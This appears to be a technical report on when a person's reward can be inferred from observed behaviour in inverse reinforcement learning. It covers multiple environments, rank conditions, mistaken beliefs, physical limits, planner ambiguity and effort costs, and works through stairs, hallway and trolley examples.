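When the reward depends on actions, the observer recovers numbers without knowing which physical acts they belong to. He might learn that a person dislikes one action by 1.61 units more than another, given the same values for the states they lead to. If the actions are pushing and pulling a door, he cannot tell which she dislikes more without knowing which label belongs to which action. In Hu and Xin's model, exchanging the labels turns a cost of effort into a cost of shirking. Their assumption that effort improves the outcome rules out this exchange, so the sign of the estimated cost depends on that assumption.

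An observer can name an action by its effect, as "the action that usually opens the door". That may be enough to describe the person's behaviour in the same building, but it isn't enough to predict what she would do if someone oiled the hinges and made pushing easier, because the observer doesn't know which of the two costs to reduce. A robot would also need to know which motor command corresponds to the action before it could apply the cost to its own movements.

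When the numbering can differ from room to room, the observer can't compare effort across rooms either. It may be reasonable to assume that pushing a door takes the same effort everywhere, which would reduce the number of rewards that fit, but he can use that assumption only if he knows which action is pushing in each room. The anchor-action method also requires this knowledge.

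## Combining several environments

Even if an observer knows a soft-optimal person's policy and the dynamics exactly, he can determine her reward only up to one free number for each state. He can determine these numbers from footage of her in a different house, but not from more footage of her in the same one. For example, in the first house he can't tell whether she likes the kitchen or enjoys the trip to it. He can tell in a house where the trip is harder, because the two motives then lead to different behaviour.

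### Two value functions and one reward

Cao and colleagues consider two environments that have the same states, actions and reward, but different dynamics or discount factors. In each one, the reward equals a known expression in the policy and the unknown value function. Write $\mathbb{E}_i[\,\cdot\,|\,s,a]$ for the average over the next states that action $a$ can lead to from state $s$ in environment $i$. Since the reward is the same, the two expressions must be equal:

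$$\big(V_1(s) - \gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}_1[V_1\,|\,s,a]\big) - \big(V_2(s) - \gamma_2\,\mathbb{E}_2[V_2\,|\,s,a]\big) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi_2(a|s)}{\pi_1(a|s)}.$$

The observer knows the right-hand side and every coefficient on the left, so $n$ states and $k$ actions give $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknown values. These equations never have a unique solution, because adding a constant to the reward changes both value functions without changing either policy. If this is the only ambiguity, the observer can solve for $V_1$ up to a constant and then calculate the reward.

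The hall shows how this works. Suppose the microphone is back, and the person has the "kitchen reward" from the earlier table, so she walks five times as often as she runs. When the partition goes up, half of her walks fail, and she walks in 43.1% of minutes, runs in 15.2% and stays in 41.7%. She now walks only 2.84 times as often as she runs. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the change shows how much a failed walk costs her:

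$$0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[V_2(\text{kitchen}) - V_2(\text{hall})\big] = \log 5 - \log 2.84 \approx 0.565.$$

The kitchen is therefore worth about 1.25 more to her than the hall. Her rate of staying then gives the difference between the rewards for a minute in each room, which is $0.1 \times 1.25 - \log 0.417 \approx 1$. Of the three rewards in the earlier table, only the kitchen reward has this difference.

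Like the earlier predictions, this calculation assumes that the reward for walking is the same whether or not the walk succeeds.

### The rank condition

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that a computer can check. Let $T_{i,a}$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

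$$\text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T_{1,a_1} & I-\gamma_2T_{2,a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T_{1,a_k} & I-\gamma_2T_{2,a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1.$$

The matrix has $2n$ columns, but the required rank is $2n - 1$ because the constant can't be determined. The matrix doesn't depend on behaviour, so an experimenter who knows the dynamics can check a pair of environments before filming anyone. The hall with and without the partition has the required rank of three. Rolland and colleagues ran 100 random trials with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 in all of them. On a grid of 100 squares, changing the share of random movement from 40% to 20% was enough to reach the required rank.

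Changing just the discount factor can also work, but only if the dynamics meet the same condition that makes a state reward identifiable in one environment. The original hall meets it, but the lift with two buttons doesn't. People can't change their patience on request, but an experimenter can change the chance that the task ends after each step, which has the same effect as discounting.

Some parts of a reward stay hidden no matter how many environments we observe a person in. If the state includes the weather, and nothing she does affects it, her behaviour can't show how much she enjoys sunshine. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable up to a constant when the state includes a variable that changes independently of her actions and of everything else.

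### Transfer without full identification

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that an observer who wants a reward that works under all dynamics must know it up to a constant. But the observer may care about only one new environment. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits the first two environments leads to optimal behaviour in a third if and only if watching an expert in the third would rule out none of those rewards. A preference for sunshine does no harm by this standard, because it doesn't affect the best policy in any environment.

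They tested this on a grid with wind, where the state included the wind's direction. The reward was not identifiable, and after four experts had acted under different wind patterns, further experts gave no more information about it. Even so, the reward inferred from those four produced the optimal policy under a new pattern. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 states, the rank was 552, short of the 799 required for identifiability. The inferred reward nevertheless predicted behaviour correctly when productivity became more volatile. The firm's reward was a weighted sum of three features, and assuming this form made it fully identifiable.

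### Environments that are almost the same

Even when a rank condition is met, small differences between environments can leave the reward almost undetermined in practice. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, here called the hall and the kitchen. The expert earns one unit of reward for each minute in the kitchen. In the first environment, she has a 75% chance of being in the hall next, whatever she does. In the second, the chance is 25%, except that one action in the hall raises it slightly.

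Suppose an observer infers the opposite reward, with a penalty of one unit for each minute in the kitchen. This reward fits the first environment perfectly, because her actions have no effect there. It almost fits the second, because they have so little effect. The rank condition is met however small that effect is, but in a third environment the mistake is serious. There, one action keeps the agent in the hall and the other takes it to the kitchen for good. An agent with the wrong reward usually stays in the hall, and loses 4.81 units of total discounted value compared with the best policy. (As printed, the formula for this environment has one state label changed and would give a loss of about 1.1. The version described here gives 4.81.)

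Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the rank condition with a measure of how different the environments are. In each environment, the changes to the reward that don't affect behaviour form a subspace with one dimension per state. The rank condition requires the two subspaces to share only the constant. The new measure uses the principal angles between the subspaces, which also show how close they are to sharing anything else. With two experts in sufficiently different environments, the loss from using an approximately correct reward is bounded under any dynamics. With one expert, the guarantee covers only small changes to the dynamics.

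Suppose the observer already knows the ratio of her walks to runs in the old hall and wants to estimate the difference in value between the rooms from the change in that ratio, with a standard error of 0.1. He needs about 4,400 minutes of recorded actions if the partition makes half of her walks fail, and about 15 million minutes if it makes 1% fail.

Liu and Lin (2026) find the same problem when firms compete, in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* A firm's choices reflect its rivals' behaviour as well as the dynamics, so the observer may also need to see rivals' behaviour vary. Varying the dynamics can't replace this. Rival entry rates of 50.0%, 50.1% and 50.2% may satisfy the rank condition but provide very little information. In the simplest case, a tenth of the variation in rivals' behaviour requires about 100 times as much data.

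Their airline data show how this can happen. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 route-quarters in which both it and American appeared. Its behaviour therefore varied little, which made its effect on American's payoffs hard to estimate. Even the most precisely estimated effect that depended on the rival had an interval 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while the observed behaviour spanned only 8.9 units.

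### Choosing which environment to watch

An experimenter who can change the environment can look for differences that reveal more about the reward. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let a learner choose the dynamics under which an expert gives each demonstration. They assume the expert is soft-optimal with a known temperature and her reward is a weighted sum of known features.

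The learner first goes through the available environments in turn to estimate the reward roughly. It then calculates how much small changes in the feature weights would alter the best policy in each environment. Each time, it picks the most informative environment, which is the one whose best policy is most sensitive to the changes that earlier demonstrations have left uncertain.

After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations in each, the largest loss in any of the available environments is at most of order

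$$\frac{d_\star d_U}{nm},$$

ignoring logarithms. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent directions in the reward that the environments can reveal together, and $d_\star$ adjusts that number for noise in the demonstrations. The bound requires that the first phase take up no more than half of the rounds and that $m$ not be too large. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves it. The number of available environments affects only how long the first phase must last. If the learner simply kept taking the environments in turn, that number would replace $d_U$ in the bound. In an environment outside the available set, there may be a further loss from parts of the reward that none of the available ones reveal, and more demonstrations can't reduce it.

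Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and five actions, using 100 demonstrations from a simulated expert. The learner chose from ten environments, which differed from one another either by about the same amount or by varying amounts. The table gives the largest loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new environments.

| Method | Equally different | Unequally different |
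|---|---|---|
| Active choice without the first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with the first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferred reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Inferring a reward helped only when the demonstrations came from several environments. With only one, the inferred reward did worse than a copied policy. Choosing environments actively mattered most when some were much more informative than others. The best version skipped the first phase, but the proof requires that phase, so the theorem doesn't explain this version's success.

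In a second test with 100 mazes, this version did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which revealed that she had no preference among the squares she could reach. All these experiments used small environments and an expert who behaved exactly as the model assumed.

### What survives without recorded actions

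All of these results assume that the observer has recorded the actions or already knows the policy. They also hold with film alone if the actions' outcome distributions are linearly independent at every state in every environment, or if the person has a state reward. In both cases, unlimited film determines her policy in each environment.

Two actions that look alike in one environment can be told apart in a second environment where they lead to different places. None of the papers above includes a derivation for this case, so the one below is new to this report.

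Film of the original hall says nothing about the difference between the rewards for walking and running, $\Delta = f(\text{walk}) - f(\text{run})$. Now suppose the person moves to House A, which has a longer hall with two doors. In one minute she can walk to the near door, which leads to the kitchen, or run to the far door, which leads to a pantry. She remains in whichever room she enters. The film now shows whether she walked or ran, and with $\lambda = 1$,

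$$\log\frac{\pi_A(\text{walk})}{\pi_A(\text{run})} = \Delta + \gamma D, \qquad D = V(\text{kitchen}) - V(\text{pantry}).$$

If she walks six times as often as she runs, then $\Delta + 0.9D = \log 6 \approx 1.79$. This doesn't determine $\Delta$, because the observer doesn't know what the two rooms are worth to her. If they are worth the same, she prefers walking to running by 1.79. If the kitchen is worth about two units more than the pantry, she likes walking and running about equally, and walks more often only to get to the kitchen.

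If the observer knew $D$, House A would be enough. He might know it if both doors led to identical kitchens, for example. Otherwise he can film her in House B, which is the same except that the kitchen and pantry have swapped places. A walk now leads to the pantry and a run to the kitchen, so

$$\log\frac{\pi_B(\text{walk})}{\pi_B(\text{run})} = \Delta - \gamma D.$$

Suppose she walks 1.5 times as often as she runs in House B. The average of the two logarithms is $\Delta = \log 3 \approx 1.10$, and half their difference is $\gamma D = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. She therefore prefers walking to running by 1.10, and the kitchen is worth 0.77 more to her than the pantry.

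The observer can now return to the original film, in which she left the hall in 80% of minutes. Both actions lead to the same room there, so she must walk three times as often as she runs, walking in 60% of minutes and running in 20%. Of the four rewards that fitted this film earlier, only the first has the right difference between walking and running, so he can predict that she will reach the kitchen in 50% of minutes with the partition up.

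The swap works because she never leaves the kitchen or the pantry, so each room has the same value in both houses. If she could go back to the hall, each room's value would also depend on what she could do next, and $D$ might differ between the houses. The observer would then have to solve for the values in each house, as Cao and colleagues do.

Even with the swap, he can't tell whether she likes the rooms or the trip to them. Her behaviour in both houses stays the same if we add one unit to the rewards for walking and running and subtract $1/\gamma$ from the value of both rooms. He still couldn't tell if her actions were recorded.

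If no environment separates walking from running, the observer needs more environments than he would with recorded actions. In the house with only a hall and a kitchen, the reward has three numbers apart from the constant, and each film supplies one constraint. He therefore needs at least three environments, compared with two when he can hear her footsteps. Even with three, more than one reward could fit, because the film combines the rewards for walking and running nonlinearly.

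### Different houses and different people

Watching one person in several houses helps the observer work out her reward, because her aims stay the same while the consequences of her actions change. Schur proposes watching several people in one house, which helps the observer identify the actions and their effects, because the house stays the same while the people's choices differ.

Watching Anna in one house and Ben in another may provide neither. If Anna goes to the kitchen more often, she may like it more, or it may be easier to reach in her house. If the observer doesn't know the dynamics, he could film several people in each of several houses. Under Schur's conditions, comparing the people within a house would give its dynamics and each person's policy. Comparing one person's policies across houses could then reveal her reward. He would also have to know that "action 1" in the first house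 is the same physical act as "action 1" in the second.

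## Goals, mistaken beliefs and physical limits

The inferences so far have assumed that the person in the film is right about the dynamics and can take every action on the observer's list. But people are often wrong about where an action leads, and they can't take some actions. Someone who never takes the stairs may dislike them, have a bad knee, or think the door at the top is locked.

### Three reasons to avoid the stairs

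Suppose an office worker takes either the lift or the stairs up from the lobby each morning, and a camera shows which. The stairs are always open. Reaching the office is worth 15 units to her, and $\lambda = 1$. If she had no reason to avoid the stairs, she would take them on half of her mornings. Each row of this table changes one part of the model.

| Explanation | What changes | Value of taking the stairs | Mornings on the stairs |
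|---|---|---|---|
| She dislikes climbing | Reward: climbing costs her 10 units | 5 | 0.0045% |
| She thinks the door is locked | Believed dynamics: she expects to turn back, take the lift and lose 10 units by being late | 5 | 0.0045% |
| She can't climb | Action set: the lift is her only option | none | 0% |

Dislike and mistaken belief would produce exactly the same film. Inability would produce a different film on about one morning in 22,000, so there is a 98.9% chance that a year of 250 working days would show no difference.

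An unavailable action is the limiting case of an action with a very large penalty. If climbing reduces her reward by $c$ units, she takes the stairs with probability $1/(1+e^{c/\lambda})$, which approaches zero as $c$ grows. The term for the stairs also disappears from her value function, so in the limit she behaves exactly like someone who can't climb. A film with no climbs therefore gives only a lower bound on the penalty. A penalty of 3 units would almost certainly have produced some climbs in 250 mornings, while a penalty of 7 would have had an 80% chance of producing none.

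The match between dislike and mistaken belief is an instance of a general rule. Write $\hat T$ for the dynamics that a soft-optimal person believes in and $T$ for the real ones. Her values $Q$ and $V$ follow the usual formulas, with $\hat T$ in place of $T$. Now give a second person correct beliefs and the reward

$$\tilde f(s,a) = f(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'}\big[\hat T(s'|s,a) - T(s'|s,a)\big]V(s').$$

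The two people have the same $Q$ and $V$, so they have the same policy. For every mistaken belief, there is a reward that produces exactly the same policy in that environment, so we can't tell from recorded actions whether a person has the mistaken belief or that reward.

The imitating reward usually depends on the action, even if the person cares only about where she is. A film may therefore fail the test for a state reward because she is wrong about where one of the routes leads, rather than because a door squeaks or a route is tiring.

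Beliefs can't reproduce the effect of every reward, because they can only make an action look as bad as the worst outcome a person can imagine for it. If being late lowered the office worker's reward by just 3 units, she would try the stairs on 4.7% of mornings even if she were certain that the door was locked, and she would then find it open. If a film shows her using the stairs regularly after one climb, that is good evidence that she had been mistaken, although most models of beliefs assume that people don't learn in this way.

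### Where recorded actions would help

With a transition reward and known dynamics, unlimited film revealed as much as recorded actions. This holds only if the person's beliefs are correct. For example, with the partition up, an observer saw the person in the hall reach the kitchen in five out of every seven minutes. The observer concluded that she ran in 57% of minutes, walked in 29% and stayed in 14%.

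Suppose instead that she thinks every walk succeeds, although half of them fail. Walking and running then seem equally good to her, so she does each in 47.6% of minutes and stays put in the other 4.8%. She still reaches the kitchen in five minutes out of seven. The observer infers that ending a minute in the kitchen is worth $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ more to her than ending it in the hall, but the true figure is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$.

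A microphone would show the observer that one of his assumptions is wrong, because no transition reward makes someone with correct beliefs walk as often as she runs while rarely staying. He still wouldn't know which one, because she might have correct beliefs and dislike running.

### Inferring what someone believes

Knowing the reward makes it easier to infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis servers by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets a reward of one for winning the game and zero otherwise. They could then use where the players served to infer how the players thought each direction affected their chances. Video of the serves would be enough for this, since the ball's flight shows which direction the server chose.

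Knowing the reward isn't enough to infer beliefs about the dynamics from a policy. With 100 states and five actions, a policy supplies only 400 independent numbers, but the beliefs consist of 49,500. Anderson and colleagues also had to restrict the form of the beliefs. And if a player avoided serving in one direction because it hurt his shoulder, their method would attribute this to a mistaken belief about winning.

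Researchers usually assume that people's beliefs are correct, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. Methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without a separate model of the dynamics, make the same assumption implicitly. Rawat and Rust find relatively little research on whether poor decisions come from wrong beliefs or from an inability to work out the best action.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer people's beliefs about dynamics from their attempts at tasks with known rewards. They assume that each person is soft-optimal according to her own beliefs, and search for the believed dynamics that make her recorded actions most likely. If all the data come from attempts to reach a single target, the method may infer a belief that every action leads straight to the best possible next state. Fitting the same beliefs to attempts at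 several targets rules this out. Reddy and colleagues also try limiting the beliefs to outcomes that some real action could produce, as when a person presses left and expects the effect of pressing right.

They first tested the method on simulated users with badly distorted beliefs in a small grid world. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that users' beliefs are correct, failed to recover the users' rewards. It recovered them accurately once it used the beliefs the new method had estimated from other tasks.

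Twelve people played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. There were six possible actions, and each of the nine landing sites counted as a separate task. The players crashed often. Reddy and colleagues assumed that they wanted to land, and estimated the physics that best explained their play. The game ran more slowly under the estimated physics than under the real physics, which is consistent with players who seemed to underestimate gravity. An observer who assumed that the players knew the real physics might have concluded that they liked crashing.

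An assistant then used the fitted physics to help the players. Each time a player pressed a control, it worked out where the player expected the craft to go and took the real action that would bring the craft closest to there. Players with the assistant had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes. They made 84 actions a minute instead of 18, and the craft's average speed fell by 30%. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

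Reddy and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that they had estimated the players' beliefs correctly. But a slower craft would also help someone who understood the physics perfectly and had slow reactions. The researchers acknowledge a similar possibility, that people who know the real dynamics may plan with a simpler version because the full one is too much to compute. The experiment therefore shows that the fitted physics was useful, but not that the players believed it was the real physics.

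Two steps of the method need the player's actions. The fitting step scores each candidate set of beliefs by how probable it makes those actions, and the assistant needs the current control input to work out what the player expects. States alone aren't enough because they result from the real dynamics, whereas the player's choice of thruster is evidence of where she thought the craft would go. If the actions' real outcome distributions are linearly independent, an observer could recover the policy from unlimited recordings of the states and then fit the beliefs, but the assistant would still need the current control input.

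Inferring rewards and beliefs together is harder. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, estimate both the reward and the dynamics, using the demonstrator's actions as evidence of where actions lead as well as what she wants. Reddy and colleagues note that the method includes the demonstrator's beliefs but in practice sets them equal to the real dynamics. When they adapted it to learn mistaken beliefs and rewards together in the grid world, it did better than chance but much worse than their own method, which learned the beliefs from tasks with known rewards.

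Another approach is to start with a probability for each explanation and update it as evidence comes in. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) models human observers this way. Its simulated observer lists every combination of a goal and a starting state of the world, then multiplies each combination's weight by the probability that combination gives to each action that follows. The model assumes that the agent knows the true state of the world, to keep the calculation manageable, so it can represent an observer's uncertainty about the world but not an agent's mistaken beliefs about it.

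By the same updating, the film of the office worker can give strong evidence that she has a reason to avoid the stairs, but it can't show which one. Suppose an observer starts with a 20% chance that she dislikes the stairs, a 10% chance that she can't climb them, a 5% chance that she thinks they are blocked, and a 65% chance that she has no reason to avoid them. For simplicity, assume that any of the three reasons would make her take the lift every time. After ten mornings in the lift, the chance that she has no reason to avoid the stairs has fallen to 0.2%. The chances of the three reasons have risen to 57%, 28.5% and 14.3%, but they are still in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, which more mornings in the lift would not change.

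### Preferences, irrationality and simplicity

People also plan badly, and in more ways than any list of false beliefs would cover. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore model a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's skill, biases and errors. A pair $(p, R)$ explains her behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is her policy. They assume the observer knows this policy completely, so the argument applies even with unlimited recorded actions.

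Every reward belongs to some pair that explains the behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$. One might hope to dismiss such explanations as contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann show that they are in fact among the simplest, if we measure an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. They give three examples:

- The person wants nothing, and follows $\pi$ regardless.
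- She gets one unit of reward for whatever $\pi$ tells her to do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She loses one unit for whatever $\pi$ tells her to do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy $\pi$, so no explanation of the behaviour can be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. Each of the three examples adds only a few lines to that program, so each is close to the minimum length.

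Similarly, we can change the sign of the reward in any sensible explanation. If the planner changes it back, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by about a line. The office worker might love the stairs and reliably do the opposite of what she wants. Observing her in more environments doesn't rule this out, because she could do this in all of them.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for a box of chocolates, and why the effect is weaker for wine. They support the conjecture with evidence that people disagree with each other, and with their own earlier judgments, about what is rational.

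The proofs show only that the degenerate explanations are within some constant of the minimum length, and the constant depends on the programming language. Under the usual form of the simplicity assumption, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. If the sensible explanation were the shortest and its rivals were 20 bits longer, it would be about a million times as probable as each of them. The case against simplicity therefore depends largely on the conjecture that human irrationality takes a lot of information to describe, which is plausible, but nobody has measured how much it takes.

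The ambiguity also doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict what the office worker will do, because all of the explanations give the same policy, which the observer already knows. It does matter to someone who wants to help her, because one explanation implies that she should take the stairs more often and another implies less often.

Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair". People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree, so they must share some assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One such assumption is that the *Lunar Lander* players wanted to land. Few people would dispute it, although no record of the players' crashes could have established it.

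Another option is to learn the planner from data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2019 study in which Shah and colleagues learned the behaviour model and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties.

### Small errors in the behaviour model

The observer may not need to know the exact planner if his model of behaviour is nearly right. Skalse and Abate study how accurate the model has to be. Some errors are harmless. Assuming the wrong temperature for a soft-optimal person, for example, only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number.

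Errors about the dynamics are much worse if the reward can depend on the next state. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they are opposites. They prove that, for any distance below 0.5, an observer who is even slightly wrong about the dynamics can't be sure of inferring a reward that close to the true one. The same applies to an observer who has the dynamics right but wrongly thinks that the person does too.

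The partition shows how a tiny error can matter. Half of all walks succeed, but suppose the observer thinks that 51% do. One candidate reward gives 0.98 for a successful walk and −1.02 for a failed one. Another gives −0.98 and 1.02. By the observer's figures, both average exactly zero, so he expects the same behaviour under both and can't choose between them. At the true success rate, a walk is worth −0.02 under the first reward and 0.02 under the second, so it is better not to walk under the first and better to walk under the second.

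The amounts in this example are tiny and would hardly matter if anything else were at stake. Skalse and Abate's scale compares only the direction of rewards, not their size. The theorem therefore shows what the observer can't guarantee, but doesn't predict that every small error will cause a large loss. The example also no longer works if walking has the same reward whether or not it succeeds.

They prove a similar result for the discount factor. This is a concern with people, who seem to discount the future differently from the standard model. Many would choose a small reward today over a larger one tomorrow, but wait the extra day if both were a year away.

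Skalse and Abate show that an observer can infer a reward far from the true one even with a model whose predicted policies are always close to the real ones, if the model's predictions change smoothly with the reward. This can happen when people have only faint preferences. Someone who prefers the stairs by 0.01 units takes them on 50.25% of mornings, while someone who prefers the lift by as much takes them on 49.75%, so an error of half a percentage point is enough for the observer to mistake one for the other. Skalse and Abate consider such faint preferences unlikely, and suggest excluding them by assumption.

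### Infants and the light box

From an early age, people seem to distinguish others' goals from their physical limits, though psychologists disagree about how early. In *Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (2002), Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a light box by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free on the table, and the others saw her do it while pretending to be cold and holding a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen free hands touched the box with their heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen the blanket.

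Gergely and colleagues concluded that the infants considered what else the adult could have done. An adult who uses her head when her hands are free must have a reason to prefer it. If her hands are busy, using her head shows only that she wants the light on. In the terms used here, the infants inferred an action-dependent reward when the adult could have used her hands, and didn't need to infer one when she couldn't. They didn't need a record of muscle forces, because they could see that the blanket occupied her hands.

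Other psychologists have proposed simpler explanations. Infants tend to put their hands on the table for support when they lean forward, so they may copy the head touch more readily when the adult's hands are there too. Paulus and colleagues, in *Imitation in Infancy* (2011), tested 95 infants in five conditions. They concluded that copying depended more on whether infants could match the movement to one they could make themselves than on whether the movement was sensible.

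Beisert and colleagues argued in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (2012) that the blanket simply distracted the infants. When they changed how much the surroundings drew the infants' attention, the difference between the two conditions reversed. The original percentages show that something about the blanket affected imitation, but they aren't reliable evidence that infants reason about physical limits.

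### What breaks the tie

The blanket example suggests that an observer of the office worker should look for evidence of what she can physically do. If he learns from a medical report that her knee can't support her on a stair, he can remove the stairs from her action set. Taking the lift every morning is then no evidence that she dislikes climbing. If the report shows that she climbs well, he can rule out inability as her reason for taking the lift, but not a mistaken belief.

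He can also change her circumstances. The table below uses the values from the start and adds the option of going home, which is worth nothing to her.

| Explanation | Takes the stairs if the lift breaks down | Takes the stairs after learning they are open |
|---|---|---|
| She dislikes climbing | 99.3% | 0.0045% |
| She thinks the door is locked | 0.0045% | 50% |
| She can't climb | 0% | 0% |

The two changes together separate all three explanations, though neither does so alone. If the lift is out of order, someone who merely dislikes climbing will still climb to the office. Telling someone that the door is open changes what she does only if she thought it was locked and believes what she is told.

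Failed attempts are also informative, because someone who only dislikes the stairs has no reason to start up them and turn back. Suppose the worker likes the stairs and the lift equally and heads for the stairs on half of her mornings, but her knee lets her finish only one climb in ten. After a failed attempt she takes the lift and is no worse off for having tried. A camera that records only how she arrives upstairs would show her arriving by the stairs on 5% of mornings. An observer who knows nothing about the knee would infer that she prefers the lift by $\log 19 \approx 2.94$ units.

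Either a record of her actions or a camera at the bottom step would show that she chose the stairs on half of her mornings. An action-free demonstration lacks this evidence whenever a failed attempt looks the same as no attempt, as when someone pushes a locked door and it doesn't move.

If someone never attempts the stairs, offering a larger reward can help show whether she is able to climb them. Suppose she goes home when the lift breaks down, although reaching the office is worth 15 units to her and she knows that the stairs are open. She probably either dislikes climbing by more than 15 units or can't do it. If she would also give up something worth 100 units, her dislike must exceed 100 units, unless she can't climb. Seeing her climb for a larger reward would show that she is able to, but if she never does, larger rewards only raise the minimum dislike that could explain her choice.

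## Effort and control costs in recorded movement

Someone who can climb stairs may still mind the effort. To learn from a recording how much she minds it, an observer must first work out how hard the movement was, which depends on her body and on anything she is carrying or pushing.

### A trolley of unknown weight

Suppose a person pushes a trolley of mass $m$ along a level floor towards a mark at $x^*$. Her push is $u$ and, without friction, the trolley's acceleration is $u/m$. She chooses the pushes that minimise

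$$\int_0^\infty \big[\,q\,(x-x^*)^2 + c\,u^2\,\big]\,dt,$$

where $q$ measures how much she dislikes being away from the mark and $c$ how much she minds effort. Since $u = m\ddot{x}$, the effort term equals $cm^2\ddot{x}^2$. Dividing everything by $q$ doesn't change which movement is best, so she behaves as if she were minimising

$$\int_0^\infty \big[\,(x-x^*)^2 + k\,\ddot{x}^2\,\big]\,dt, \qquad k = \frac{cm^2}{q}.$$

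The movement depends on $c$, $m$ and $q$ only through $k$. If she starts from rest at a distance $d$, the distance left after $t$ seconds is

$$d\,e^{-\omega t}(\cos\omega t + \sin\omega t), \qquad \omega = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,k^{1/4}}.$$

She first reaches the mark after about $3.33\,k^{1/4}$ seconds, overshoots it by 4% of the starting distance and comes back. The following three people would all produce the same film with an empty trolley:

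| Mass (kg) | $c$ | $q$ | $k$ | Reaches the mark | With 10 kg added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 3.33 s | 4.71 s |
| 20 | 0.25 | 100 | 1 | 3.33 s | 4.08 s |
| 10 | 2 | 200 | 1 | 3.33 s | 4.71 s |

The person in the second row pushes a trolley twice as heavy as the first person's and minds effort a quarter as much. Their movements always look the same on film while the trolleys are empty, but differ once the trolleys are loaded.

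An observer who knows the mass can calculate $c/q = k/m^2$. He can also work out every push from the acceleration, so a record of the pushes would add nothing. He still can't tell the first and third rows apart, but they differ only in the scale of the costs and lead to the same behaviour under any load. If he thinks the trolley is 10% heavier than it is, however, his estimate of $c/q$ will be 17% too low.

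He can also find the mass by adding a known load. In this model, the time she takes is proportional to $\sqrt{m}$. If adding 10 kg increases her time from 3.33 to 4.71 seconds, a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, the load has doubled the mass, so the empty trolley weighs 10 kg. This assumes that she minds effort as much as before and knows how heavy the trolley has become.

### Effort mistaken for a preference

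An observer who leaves effort out of his model can still explain the film, since some transition reward always fits. He can calculate the trolley's acceleration from its speeds in successive pictures and treat $k\ddot{x}^2$ as a dislike of sudden changes in speed. This fits the empty trolley perfectly. But that dislike alone wouldn't make her slower with a heavier load, so he predicts that she will still take 3.33 seconds with the extra 10 kg, when she actually takes 4.71 seconds.

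An observer who ignores effort can also mistake it for dislike of a place. Suppose two routes to the station take equally long, but one goes over a hill, and the effort of climbing it reduces a soft-optimal person's reward by two units. With $\lambda = 1$, she takes the hill on 12% of mornings, and the observer concludes that she dislikes the hilltop by two units. If a heavy rucksack doubled the effort penalty, she would take the hill on only 1.8% of mornings, and if an electric bicycle removed it, she would take the hill on half of them. The observer would predict 12% in both cases. If he planned a holiday for her, he might also leave out a summit that she could reach by cable car and would love.

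### What counts as effort

For an arm, the relevant forces are the torques, or turning forces, at the joints. The equation of motion gives the net torques, as it does for a robot, but not what each muscle did. Ritz, Leng and Shenhav (2021), in *Cognitive control as a multivariate optimization problem*, point out that opposing muscles can produce the same action in many ways, because more contraction in one can offset more in the other. If the muscle that bends the elbow contributes 15 newton-metres and the one that straightens it contributes 10, the net torque is 5, which the first muscle could also produce alone. If effort is the sum of the squared muscle torques, it is 325 with both muscles and 25 with one, although the arm moves identically.

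*Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* (Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues, 2011) cites evidence that people tense opposing muscles together more when a pointing task demands greater accuracy in the same time, and that this uses more energy. A film of a careful movement may therefore make it look less tiring than it was.

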